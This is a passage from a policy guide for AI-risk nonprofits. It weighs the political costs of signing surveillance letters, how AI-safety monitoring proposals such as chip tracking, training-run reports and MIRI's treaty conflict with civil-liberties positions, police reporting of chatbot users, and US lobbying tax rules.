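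Calling for warrant requirements or for closing the data broker loophole resembles the advocacy in the second study. A letter denouncing the Trump administration's immigration agents falls somewhere between such advocacy and an endorsement.

A board can roughly estimate the difference. Suppose ten of the example group's 20 employees work on frontier AI rules. At the average of 0.4 percentage points per person implied by the earlier comparison of staff years, they add 4 points to the chance of a testing law. Suppose half of that, 2 points, depends on Republicans who are willing to work with the group. If signing an immigration letter creates a 10 percent chance of losing a quarter of their cooperation, the expected loss is 0.05 points (2 × 0.25 × 0.1). An additional staff year costs $200,000 and adds 0.2 points, so making up the loss would take $50,000 of extra work, fifty times the $1,000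 of staff time for the signature.

For a letter on Section 702 with Republican co-signers, the chance might be 1 percent, and the same calculation gives $5,000. Both probabilities are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to them. The policy director can refine them before signing by asking three or four friendly Republican aides how their employers would react.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

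*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published on March 4, leaves out surveillance. Its supporters form the broadest left-right coalition that a frontier-risk group has built on AI. They include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Progressive Democrats of America. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists individual endorsers, including Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security advisor Susan Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

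The 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. On liberty, the signers declare that AI must not curtail free speech, religious practice or association, and that people should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data. They mention authoritarian interests once, saying that AI must be free from them. The words "surveillance" and "immigration" do not appear.

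A civil liberties lawyer could use these principles to argue against Mobile Fortify, since someone who expects a face scan at a protest may stay home. Bannon could endorse the same principles while thinking of a technology company that suspends conservatives' accounts. Signers also agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so they can still disagree about what each one implies.

The coalition may have depended on the omission, or nobody may have proposed the subject. Most of the principles concern what companies do, and the drafters finished a month before the Pentagon's ultimatum made government use of AI a national story. But they met while ICE's operations in Minneapolis filled the news, and people looking for common ground between Bannon and Progressive Democrats of America had good reason to avoid the subject.

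The declaration's popularity doesn't show which principles both parties support. Hardin reports that 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and calls the principles popular across the political spectrum, but gives no figures by party. The percentages Hardin gives are also only for the two most popular of the 33 principles.

The institute's actions outside the coalition are more instructive. It published Tegmark's statement on the Pentagon five days before the declaration and signed the letter on Section 702 fifteen days after it. It acted in its own name both times, so Beck and the Institute for Family Studies did not have to defend either position. The example group could do the same, but it would have to tell its conservative partners about the letter in advance, because they will hear about it anyway and would rather hear about it from the group than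 from a reporter.

### Reasons to discount the cost

Some people will also read silence about ICE as a position. A group that signs letters about Americans' data but never about ICE may appear to care about surveillance only when it affects citizens. Employees may feel this most strongly, especially those whose families have reason to fear a face scan. The Bores advertisements also show that a connection with ICE can do as much harm among Democrats as opposition to ICE can do among Republicans.

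Staying silent still usually does a group less political harm than taking a position, because few people notice it. The organizers of a letter know who declined to sign, for example, but its readers don't. People are more likely to notice when a reporter has asked the group for comment or when the group has already commented on a closely related subject. The group can then explain that it chooses its positions based on its mission. This answer will satisfy some critics if the group gave the same one under presidents of both parties.

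Another objection is that AI policy is becoming partisan regardless of what any one nonprofit does. The clearest example is Guardrails Action, a 501(c)(4) that launched in June 2026 alongside a super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The American Prospect names Adam Green, co-founder of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, as a founding board member. Shaunna Thomas, who leads the super PAC with Leah Hunt-Hendrix, told The New York Times that people can still stop "this autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector" (quoted in Blavity). *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians in October of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation.

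Others had pushed in the same direction for months. In January, 11 groups urged the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to break with "Trump's deregulatory vision", Axios reported. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* describes five influential progressives, most prominently Sanders, who are building a confrontational message for their party on data centers, job losses and the AI industry's political spending.

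Yet the partisan sorting is far from complete. The Guardrails Alliance spent its first $1.2 million of general-election advertising against two Republicans and a Democrat because Leading the Future had backed them. The Democrat's opponent was a democratic socialist, so even this choice favored the left. Among Republicans, DeSantis works with the Future of Life Institute, the Senate committee's majority accepted rules on military AI, and Vice President JD Vance told Air Force cadets to be "jealous and selfish" about their role in decisions. Senator Thom Tillis called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric", according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, though he was retiring and would not face another primary.

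The climate debate suggests what a group can lose while an issue is still in this state. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied decades of American news coverage and concluded that Republican voters turned skeptical largely in reaction to seeing Democratic politicians speak for climate action. Those cues came from party leaders, not nonprofits, so a single letter will not have the same effect. But Republican contacts are scarce among frontier-risk groups, and they become scarcer as the parties divide.

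If AI becomes a wholly partisan issue, the example group would lose Republican cooperation even without the immigration letter, so the letter would cost it almost nothing. If the board puts the chance of that at 30 percent, the expected cost falls from $50,000 to $35,000. The objection removes nearly all of the cost only if the board is certain that AI will become wholly partisan.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, and from January their committee chairs will decide which bills get a hearing. Some of those chairs oppose ICE's use of facial recognition, and a group that has also publicly opposed it may find it easier to get a meeting with them. Wyden told Sledge that real reform of Section 702 had never felt so close.

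Passing federal rules for frontier AI will still take Republican votes in 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and if President Trump vetoes one, overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require a great many Republicans. The elections made Democratic support more useful for getting a bill started, but Republican support is no less necessary for passing it. A group that works mainly in state capitals has to assess each state separately, since a position that does it no harm in Sacramento could end its work in Tallahassee.

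The new Congress may also produce different immigration bills. A bill requiring a warrant or an independent audit for face scans by any federal agency could attract Republicans like Lee and Davidson, who already support warrants for Section 702 searches. If one of them sponsors it, the example group can ask its Republican aides the same question again and may get a different answer.

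## Conflicts with safety proposals that need monitoring

The defense bill that may restore Section 702 may also include the Chip Security Act, which would check where exported AI chips end up. A frontier-risk group that opposes warrantless searches of Americans' messages but supports the chip checks could ask the same legislative aide to limit one kind of monitoring and add another. The aide may well ask how the requests fit together, which depends on what each measure monitors, who holds the data and whether the data identify anyone.

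### What each proposal watches

The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, under the version that a House committee passed in March. The mechanism must show whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this text and points out that Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including audits at the buyer's site. The most demanding is a "ping", a signal that the chip has to answer. Nvidia told Representative Bill Foster that it could do this, though its trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair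 Tim Scott backed stricter limits on chip sales to China, which committee members want in the defense bill (Politico, quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

A ping can locate a chip because signals in optical fiber travel no faster than about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A reply from Beijing, nearly 4,500 kilometers away, would take about 45 milliseconds. The check reveals the chip's rough location but not how anyone uses it.

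Reports of large training runs concern companies more than individuals. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover runs starting at 10²² operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach in about a week. Before such a run, developers would have to submit all their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. Training data can include names and health records, so the draft requires logs of who has viewed the data and forbids inspectors to take it away.

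A buyer who cannot import chips can rent them from a cloud company, so some proposals add identity checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are and report those who train large models. The companies would hold customers' names and payment details and give some of them to the government.

AI companies already scan conversations with their models for attempts to make biological weapons or break into computers. They use classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, and send some flagged conversations to human reviewers. The company has the text and can usually trace the account to a person.

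MIRI's draft treaty would also monitor people who have done nothing wrong. Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips. The draft therefore restricts research too, and proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and stationing auditors inside some organizations. A follow-up from MIRI, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 ways to check compliance. Whistleblower channels are the mildest, and others include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors, sting operations, and classifiers that read every prompt and answer processed on monitored chips.

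Of these proposals, philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the most extensive monitoring. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it, and humanity has not drawn one yet. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if anyone could build one at home, a few people among billions would use it, and police would arrive too late. Bostrom argues that a civilization in that position would need the ability to watch nearly everyone nearly all the time, and he imagines people wearing tags with cameras and microphones. He presents this as a consideration to weigh against the danger of tyranny, and does not recommend building the system now.

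A more recent forum essay, *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, similarly argues that as technology lets attackers do more damage, predicting attacks becomes more valuable, and governments will probably not give up the tools for doing so. It proposes monitoring the officials who use bulk surveillance, so that any who misuse it are caught.

Bostrom's argument depends on whether there is a black ball (a civilization-destroying technology) that is cheap to use and impossible to defend against. Even if there is, whoever ran the surveillance tags he describes would hold the information a would-be autocrat needs. Frontier-risk groups oppose bulk searches for the same reason. A board that accepts Bostrom's argument cannot honestly sign a statement that mass surveillance is wrong in all circumstances, though it can say that nothing today justifies it.

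| Proposal | What someone watches | Who holds the data | Does it identify people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Exported chips | Chip maker, exporter or Commerce Department | Rarely; it identifies the buyer, usually a company |
| Training-run reports | Code, data and computing used | Developer and regulator | Sometimes, through the training data |
| Cloud identity checks | Customers who rent computing | Cloud company; the government gets some reports | Yes, when the customer is an individual |
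| Scanning for biological or cyber misuse | Conversations with a model | AI company | Usually, through the account |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Chips, training runs and researchers | National agencies and an international body | Yes, for researchers |
| Bostrom's near-total surveillance | Everyone | Governments | Yes |

### Testing the exact wording

A board can find most contradictions by asking whether the exact wording of the letter, in its introduction as well as its demands, would forbid the group's own proposal. For example, a demand about data brokers may cause no trouble, but an opening sentence saying that nobody should monitor people without suspicion rules out half the proposals in the table above.

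The Section 702 letters of March and June demand that the government get a court order before it buys personal data. This would not affect AI companies that scan their own services, or the reports that chip makers, developers and cloud companies would send the government, since the law would require those reports and the government would not be buying them. MIRI would have to accept a limit, because the easiest way to track where thousands of researchers work is to buy employment records, and American agencies would need a court order for each purchase. That would slow the treaty's inspectors without stopping them. The June letter also demands a warrant before officials read an American's messages in the Section 702 database, which would have a similar effect. Scher wants intelligence agencies to use intercepted communications against organizations likely to break the rules, and names OpenAI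 and Anthropic as examples of high-risk organizations. Under the June wording, an official would need a judge's approval before searching the database for one of their American employees.

A moratorium on ICE's use of facial recognition in the street looks even safer, since no frontier-risk group needs ICE to scan faces. A broader halt could conflict with the enforcement of chip export controls, because Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, investigates illegal exports of sensitive technology, including smuggled AI chips. The January letter called for a halt to all of ICE's surveillance technology if Congress would not block the agency's funding, and this might take away tools that investigators use to track shipments. A group that supports both the halt and the Chip Security Act should ask the organizers for an exception, or sign only the narrower demand.

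A general ban on "AI mass surveillance" is the hardest wording to assess, because its effect depends on three words that people use loosely. If "surveillance" means watching people, the ban would allow chip checks and training-run reports. If the ban covers only government agencies, companies could keep scanning for biological misuse, but a law requiring them to scan and send the results to an agency would probably violate it. If the ban covers everyone, it would prohibit a classifier that reads hundreds of millions of conversations, since that is AI mass surveillance in the ordinary sense of the words, however good its purpose. MIRI's proposal to read all prompts and answers on monitored chips would violate either version, because governments would oversee the reading.

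| Proposal | Court order for purchases | Moratorium on one agency's tools | General ban on AI mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Compatible | Compatible if the smuggling investigators keep their tools | Compatible |
| Training-run reports | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Cloud identity checks | Compatible | Compatible | Depends on the definition |
| Scanning for misuse | Compatible | Compatible | Forbidden if the ban covers companies or laws that make them scan |
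| MIRI's research checks | Compatible, with court orders for purchased records | Compatible | Mostly forbidden |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill avoids this conflict because its ban on domestic mass surveillance covers only the Defense Department. It would not stop a company from scanning its own model or a Commerce Department official from checking on a chip.

The test catches only contradictions in the text. Bostrom's tags would pass the first wording, since a government that makes everyone wear a camera has no need to buy the footage. But an ally who later discovered that a co-signer wanted such a system would feel deceived, and pointing out that the letter mentioned only purchases would be a poor defense. A board should therefore also compare the letter's reasons with its own.

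### The charge of inconsistency

A critic could accuse frontier-risk groups of inconsistency. They say they oppose bulk surveillance because it helps people seize power, yet one of them has drafted a treaty that would create an international body with lists of chips, records of training runs and files on researchers. The draft agreement addresses whether the plan would enable authoritarianism and concedes that parts of it could be abused. It then cites a precedent for its methods, saying that the American government "already conducts extensive surveillance (including against U.S. persons)", which is the surveillance the March and June letters were meant to restrict.

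The critic will add that chip monitoring would have to expand to individuals' computers or to researchers. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and it estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. A single chip in someone's office would then be subject to monitoring. The draft says that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would certainly not be "morally desirable". To avoid this, it would stop the research that produces better methods, but enforcing that would mean monitoring researchers.

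According to a study Scher cites, about half the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing than eight H100s provide. No known technique could find every cluster of that size. If small experiments can escape chip monitoring, governments will look for the people who run them. A breakthrough in training models across ordinary internet connections would give them another reason to do so.

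The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), attacks frontier AI rules more broadly. Patel expects AI systems to do nearly all work within 20 years, including soldiers' and police work, so whoever controls AI would control almost everything else. Patel argues that safety rules would give governments a way to take that control, because officials could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk". For example, if a developer trained a model to refuse to help an agency prosecute political enemies, a government could call the refusal an autonomy risk and ban the model. Patel's evidence is the Pentagon dispute, in which officials threatened Anthropic with two laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Patel argues that a law written for AI would give a "power hungry leader" a much stronger tool than those laws.

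Patel is also concerned about surveillance. In the same essay, Patel estimates that AI could already process a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and expects the price to fall tenfold annually. At that rate, it would be $30 million after three years. Instead of a general regulator for AI, Patel wants laws against AI-powered mass surveillance by the government and bans on specific destructive acts such as cyberattacks.

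A frontier-risk group can fairly answer part of this. The government put pressure on Anthropic without any AI safety law, so the absence of one does not protect companies from coercion. Legislators can also define catastrophic risk narrowly. California's SB 53 ties it to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which would not cover a model criticizing tariffs. Patel also admits that some regulation is inevitable and could help companies coordinate on safety, but has not been shown a design that would be safe from abuse.

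The argument is strongest when officials can approve or stop training. A hostile government could do a great deal with that power, but little with a duty to publish test results. Under MIRI's draft, the international body could pause a run if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which is the kind of phrase Patel fears. The body would at least answer to several governments, and no single president could give it orders. A national licensing agency would lack even that protection.

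Patel's argument is a reason for a board to sign an anti-surveillance letter. If frontier AI rules may one day give a bad government more power, the people who propose those rules have a special duty to limit what the government can do with AI and personal data.

### Replies, and how far they go

The simplest reply is that monitoring hardware is different from monitoring people, and this holds up well for the Chip Security Act. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so a rule on such chips affects data centers and very few households. The act also covers only chips that leave the United States or move within a foreign country. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats location checks as a way to enforce export controls against large-scale smuggling. Such checks are similar to a customs officer's inspection of a shipping container.

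Chip location checks become a way to monitor customers when a regulator combines the locations with other records. Cloud companies' account records show who uses the chips, and usage logs show what those customers ran. The checks can stay as harmless as their supporters promise if the law forbids the regulator to collect account records or usage logs, or to use chip locations for anything except export enforcement.

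Another reply is that inspectors can check compliance while learning very little else, which is the aim of privacy-preserving verification. Training a model usually needs far more traffic between chips than running one does, so an inspector who measures a data center's traffic, electricity and heat may be able to tell training from ordinary use without reading the content being processed. An operator could declare what its chips did last month, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the declaration. For code, Scher suggests an AI reviewer that works inside the company, reads all the code and sends out only its finding, such as that a program contains a prohibited training method. Human inspectors would see more only after a warning.

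These designs are promising, but most are not ready. MIRI's draft agreement estimates that secure on-chip mechanisms would take two to five more years to develop, and it relies at first on inspectors with physical access. Measuring traffic can show that someone is running a model without showing whether the model is designing a virus. Finding that out requires a person or program to read the text. A government in a hurry may choose a method that already exists, even if it reveals more than necessary.

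Privacy also depends on who controls the software. A company can switch a classifier from detecting pathogen recipes to detecting protest plans, and users would notice no difference. The design therefore protects users only if outsiders can inspect the list of categories and each revision to it.

The most useful reply is that warrants and audits can constrain both kinds of monitoring. A frontier-risk group can ask for the same four safeguards whether the government wants to find an immigrant or a rogue AI developer. A judge must approve any search that identifies a person, the agency must delete data it does not need, an independent auditor must check the agency's work, and the agency must publish how often it searches. Scher proposes something close to the first safeguard, with an international judge whom the host country has accepted. A group that already advocates audits of AI companies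 has little reason to object to audits of government agencies.

MIRI's drafters also expect that if nobody stops the race, between one and ten people will control the most powerful technology ever built, which they consider a much greater danger to freedom than inspectors. This will persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, but not a civil liberties lawyer who thinks it is science fiction. The number of people affected may be a better argument for the lawyer, since the treaty would most closely monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, while data brokers sell records on most of the population. Even so, Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse the methods for "political repression", and the monitored researchers would have done nothing to deserve suspicion.

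### Reporting chatbot users to the police

The conflict is hardest to resolve when a company reads its users' conversations and reports some to the police. A school shooting in Canada made this a political issue in 2026.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia. Human reviewers banned the account for violating the company's rules on violence but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then discovered that the user had opened a second account after the ban.

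Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, and on February 26 its vice president of global policy replied with a letter of commitments (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had already made its criteria for police reports more flexible, so it could report a conversation even if the user never mentioned a target, means and time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police and a periodic review of the thresholds in its detection software. On the same day, Anthropic publicly refused to drop the ban on mass surveillance from its Pentagon contract. Within 24 hours, the public was hearing both objections to surveillance by one AI company and complaints that another hadn't monitored a user closely enough.

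Part of the difficulty is that any search for a very rare kind of person also flags many other people. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning serious violence. The detection software catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else. Human reviewers then read the private conversations of 450 dangerous users and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the reviewers recognize all the dangerous users and clear 98 percent of the others, the police get 1,450 reports, of which 1,000 concern people who planned nothing. If looser criteria mean that the reviewers clear only 90 percent, the false reports rise to 5,000 while the number of dangerous people reported stays at 450.

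*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) made the privacy case soon after the shooting. Geist conceded that reporting the killer would have been better in hindsight, but argued that lower reporting thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and expose innocent people to police investigations. The same duty to report could then spread to email, text messages and stored documents. Geist wanted companies to publish their standards and how many reports they make each year, and the government to develop uniform rules if those standards proved too strict.

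Others want a law on when to report. The Tyee (2026) argues that Parliament should set the threshold with help from mental health, privacy and police experts, and that an independent body should sort the cases. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, supports mandatory reporting but warns that a surprise police visit can escalate and cause serious harm. It proposes that experts screen conversations first, but acknowledges that a case like Tumbler Ridge might still be unclear.

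The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and adopt crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. The founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, a nonprofit, called it an important first step whose effect would depend on the details. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general has also requested a change in federal criminal law, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

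The ACLU lawyer Jennifer Granick expects more lawsuits in the United States over the duty to report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026). A frontier-risk group that works with the ACLU on data brokers could end up opposing it in such a case, so the group should raise the subject at the start.

A group can reduce the conflict by distinguishing between blocking users and reporting them. When a company's software flags a conversation, the company can refuse to answer or close the account, which stops the model from helping without informing anyone outside the company, or it can give the user's name to the police. Most of the protection against biological weapons comes from refusing to answer, at least while the dangerous knowledge is hard to get elsewhere. A law can require companies to block such requests without requiring them to report everyone who makes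 one.

Blocking does not stop everyone. The killer in British Columbia got a second account, and someone determined to make a pathogen can run an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company is scanning. A board that worries most about such people will want companies to report some users to the police, including a few before the danger is imminent. It should then admit that it supports limited surveillance and specify the limits.

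### Wording a group could sign

The example group supports chip location checks, reports of large training runs, and company scanning for biological and cyber misuse. It could propose this text to the organizers of a letter, or publish it under its own name:

> Government agencies should need a court order before they buy personal data about people in the United States, or search such data for a particular person. No agency should use AI to compile files on people whom it has no specific reason to suspect. Information collected under AI safety laws should cover chips, models and companies, and should identify individuals only where less intrusive information is not enough. When it identifies someone, the same court orders, deletion deadlines, independent audits and published yearly totals should apply. AI companies may scan their own services to block serious misuse. They should report a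 user to the police without a court order only when they have good reason to believe someone's life is in imminent danger.

All three of the group's proposals survive this wording. Chip checks and training-run reports need no file on any person, and the fifth sentence protects the scanning. The last sentence has a price that the board should know before it votes: the reviewers who banned the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 saw no imminent plan, so under this text they would still not have called the police. A board that finds this unacceptable can replace the last sentence:

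The law should define the threats that companies must report, and trained reviewers independent of the company should confirm each one before the police learn the user's name.

MIRI could not sign either version, because tracking where researchers work means keeping files on people nobody suspects of wrongdoing, and the second sentence forbids agencies to use AI to compile such files. It could sign the first sentence alone if its inspectors were willing to go to a judge.

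## What tax law and funders allow

Once a board has acceptable wording for a letter, it must check that the organization's tax status and grants allow it to sign. For a single letter, they nearly always do. American tax law restricts how much a 501(c)(3) spends on lobbying far more than it restricts what the lobbying is about. Problems arise when a surveillance campaign and the group's work on frontier AI rules have to share that spending limit.

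### The lobbying limit

By default, lobbying may not be a substantial part of a 501(c)(3)'s activities, and the law gives no figure for "substantial". Section 501(h) of the tax code lets most charities choose a limit in dollars instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the rates, which fall as a charity's spending rises. For the example group they work out as follows:

| Part of yearly spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
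|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $2.5 million | 5% | $125,000 |
| Total: $4 million | | $350,000 |

Under the statute as FindLaw reproduces it, the example group may spend at most a quarter of its $350,000 limit, or $87,500, on appeals to the public. Spending on a separate fundraising unit doesn't count when calculating the limit, so if $200,000 of the group's $4 million went to such a unit, its limit would drop to $340,000. The limit for any charity reaches its maximum of $1 million at $17 million of spending.

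At $100 an hour, a $350,000 limit covers 3,500 hours of lobbying. Suppose the ten employees who work on frontier AI rules spend 15 percent of their time lobbying and the rest on research, meetings with agencies and other work that doesn't count toward the limit. Their lobbying would use $300,000, leaving $50,000, which would cover fifty sign-ons at $1,000 each but only a quarter of a staff year. If the group hired someone to lobby full time on the data broker loophole, it would exceed the limit by $150,000 and owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $37,500.

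A charity can also lose its exemption if its lobbying spending over four years averages more than 150 percent of the Section 501(h) limit. For the example group, that threshold is $525,000 a year. The new lobbyist would bring the group's spending to $500,000 a year, only $25,000 below it.

The limit on public appeals applies separately. A group that spent $200,000 on lobbying legislators and $100,000 on public appeals would be under its overall limit but $12,500 over the limit on public appeals, and would owe $3,125 in tax. Creating a second charity doesn't provide a second set of limits if the same people control its decisions on legislation, because the statute then treats the two charities as one.

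A charity chooses the dollar limit by filing Form 5768 at any time during the tax year it wants covered. A group whose tax year is the calendar year can still file in time if it receives a letter in December.

### Which acts count as lobbying

The federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) defines direct lobbying as a communication with a legislator or legislative employee that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A specific proposal counts as legislation even if it is not yet a bill. An appeal to the public counts as grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages readers to act, for example by giving a legislator's phone number.

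Courts and executive agencies are not legislative bodies, so a group may urge a department to change its own practices without using any of its lobbying limit, unless the main purpose is to influence legislation. Alliance for Justice's *Administrative Advocacy*, a guide for nonprofits, applies the same rule to executive orders and to officials such as sheriffs and police chiefs.

| Act | Does it count? | Why |
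|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter to Congress on renewing Section 702 | Yes, as direct lobbying | It takes a view on specific legislation |
| Signing a letter to Congress against ICE funding | Yes, as direct lobbying | A funding bill is legislation |
| Signing a letter to DHS about Mobile Fortify | Generally no | It concerns a department's own practice |
| Joining a court brief | Generally no | A court is not a legislative body |
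| Asking a city council to ban facial recognition | Yes, as direct lobbying | A council is a legislative body |
| Asking a police chief to stop using it | Generally no | A police chief is an executive official |
| Praising a bill in a newsletter | No, if readers are not encouraged to act | Grassroots lobbying needs a call to action |
| Adding "write to your senator" | Yes, as grassroots lobbying | It is a call to action |

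Some letters include both lobbying and other requests. In the Alliance for Secure AI's February letter on the Pentagon, the requests for testimony and documents were not lobbying, since the signers weren't asking for a bill to pass or fail. The request for regular reports would count as lobbying if the signers wanted Congress to require the reports by law. A lawyer can settle this in an hour, or the group can count the whole $1,000 as lobbying.

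A witness who opposes a bill in uninvited testimony is lobbying. The law exempts technical advice that a witness gives in response to a committee's written request. An email from one senator's aide does not qualify as a committee request, so a reply that supports a bill normally counts toward the organization's lobbying limit.

Research has its own exception. A study may conclude that Congress should pass a particular bill, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly, is available to people on both sides, and does not tell readers to contact legislators. The $8,000 summary of re-identification research described earlier could qualify. But if the group mailed it to supporters within six months with a request to call Congress, the $8,000 could count as grassroots lobbying. Under the regulation, the group could avoid this by first distributing the study widely without the request, for instance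 to universities and newspapers.

The lobbying rules are a poor guide to political risk. EPIC's letter against Mobile Fortify did not count toward its signers' lobbying limits, but it exposed them to much more partisan risk than the Section 702 letters, which did count.

### Elections and the 501(c)(4)

A 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. The ban is absolute, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, and a charity that breaks it can lose its exemption. Voter guides and public forums are allowed if they show no bias toward a candidate. The example group could explain to voters what Section 702 does. But if the AI industry's super PAC attacks a legislator who sponsored the group's bill, the group may not run an advertisement urging people to vote for that legislator.

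A letter that criticizes ICE is not in itself election campaigning, but it could become so if it includes, for example, a line about which party deserves to win in November. If the organizers have drafted a press release, the signer should read it as well as the letter, because it could contain a similar line.

A 501(c)(4) has more freedom than a charity: according to the IRS, lobbying may be its main activity. It may also do some work on election campaigns, as long as that is not its main activity, though it may owe tax on what it spends. When it asks for money, it may have to tell donors that their gifts are not deductible, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. A charity cannot lobby too much and convert later, because one that loses its 501(c)(3) status for excessive lobbying cannot become a 501(c)(4).

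Many organizations run one of each. The Center for AI Safety has its Action Fund, for example, and Demand Progress has a charitable arm. The Supreme Court pointed to this arrangement in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying. Thomas and Kindell, in *Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*, an IRS training text, list four conditions for the agency to treat a charity's 501(c)(4) as separate:

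1. It is separately organized.
2. It keeps its own records and bank accounts.
3. Employees who work for both divide their time according to what they do for each.
4. The two organizations divide the cost of shared offices, equipment and services reasonably.

If an analyst costs $200,000 a year and spends 30 percent of their time lobbying for the 501(c)(4), the 501(c)(4) must pay $60,000, including its share of the rent. If the charity pays instead, the IRS may treat the lobbying as the charity's own. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Affiliated Organizations* advises the charity to pay no more than its fair share of a shared employee's cost.

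A second organization makes sense for a group that regularly reaches its limit. Because it needs its own accounts and donors, it isn't worth creating just to sign a few letters.

### What private foundations may fund

A private foundation pays a tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. The IRS (2004) defines earmarking as an oral or written agreement that the grantee will use the money to lobby. Without such an agreement, a foundation can give general support to a charity that lobbies, and the charity may spend the money on lobbying up to its own limit. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells its funder about its work on state mental health laws, and the funder owes no tax even if its money later pays for that work.

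Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation may support a project that includes lobbying if its grants do not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. Suppose the example group plans a $200,000 project on data brokers, with $140,000 for research and $60,000 for lobbying. One foundation may give up to $140,000. Two foundations may fund the full $200,000 by giving $100,000 each, because the limit applies to each foundation separately.

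The group should keep to the budget it submitted. If it spends $90,000 on lobbying instead of $60,000, the foundation owes no tax for that year, provided it had no reason to doubt the budget. But if the foundation learns about the overspending, it has reason to doubt the group's next budget.

Many grant agreements are stricter than the law. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) reports that many funders, to avoid the tax, forbid lobbying with any grant that isn't general support. Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying* (2024) calls such a clause "unnecessarily restrictive" when the grantee is a public charity. A group bound by this kind of clause can still use the grant to write to DHS or join a court brief, if the work fits the grant's purpose. It needs other money for a letter to Congress, and timesheets that show which money it used.

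A private foundation that makes a grant to a 501(c)(4) must make all reasonable efforts to ensure that the grant does not pay for lobbying. Lobbying by 501(c)(4)s therefore depends mostly on money from individuals and funders other than private foundations. A charity such as a community foundation may earmark a grant to another charity for lobbying, but the amount counts against the granting charity's own lobbying limit.

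### What the main funders support

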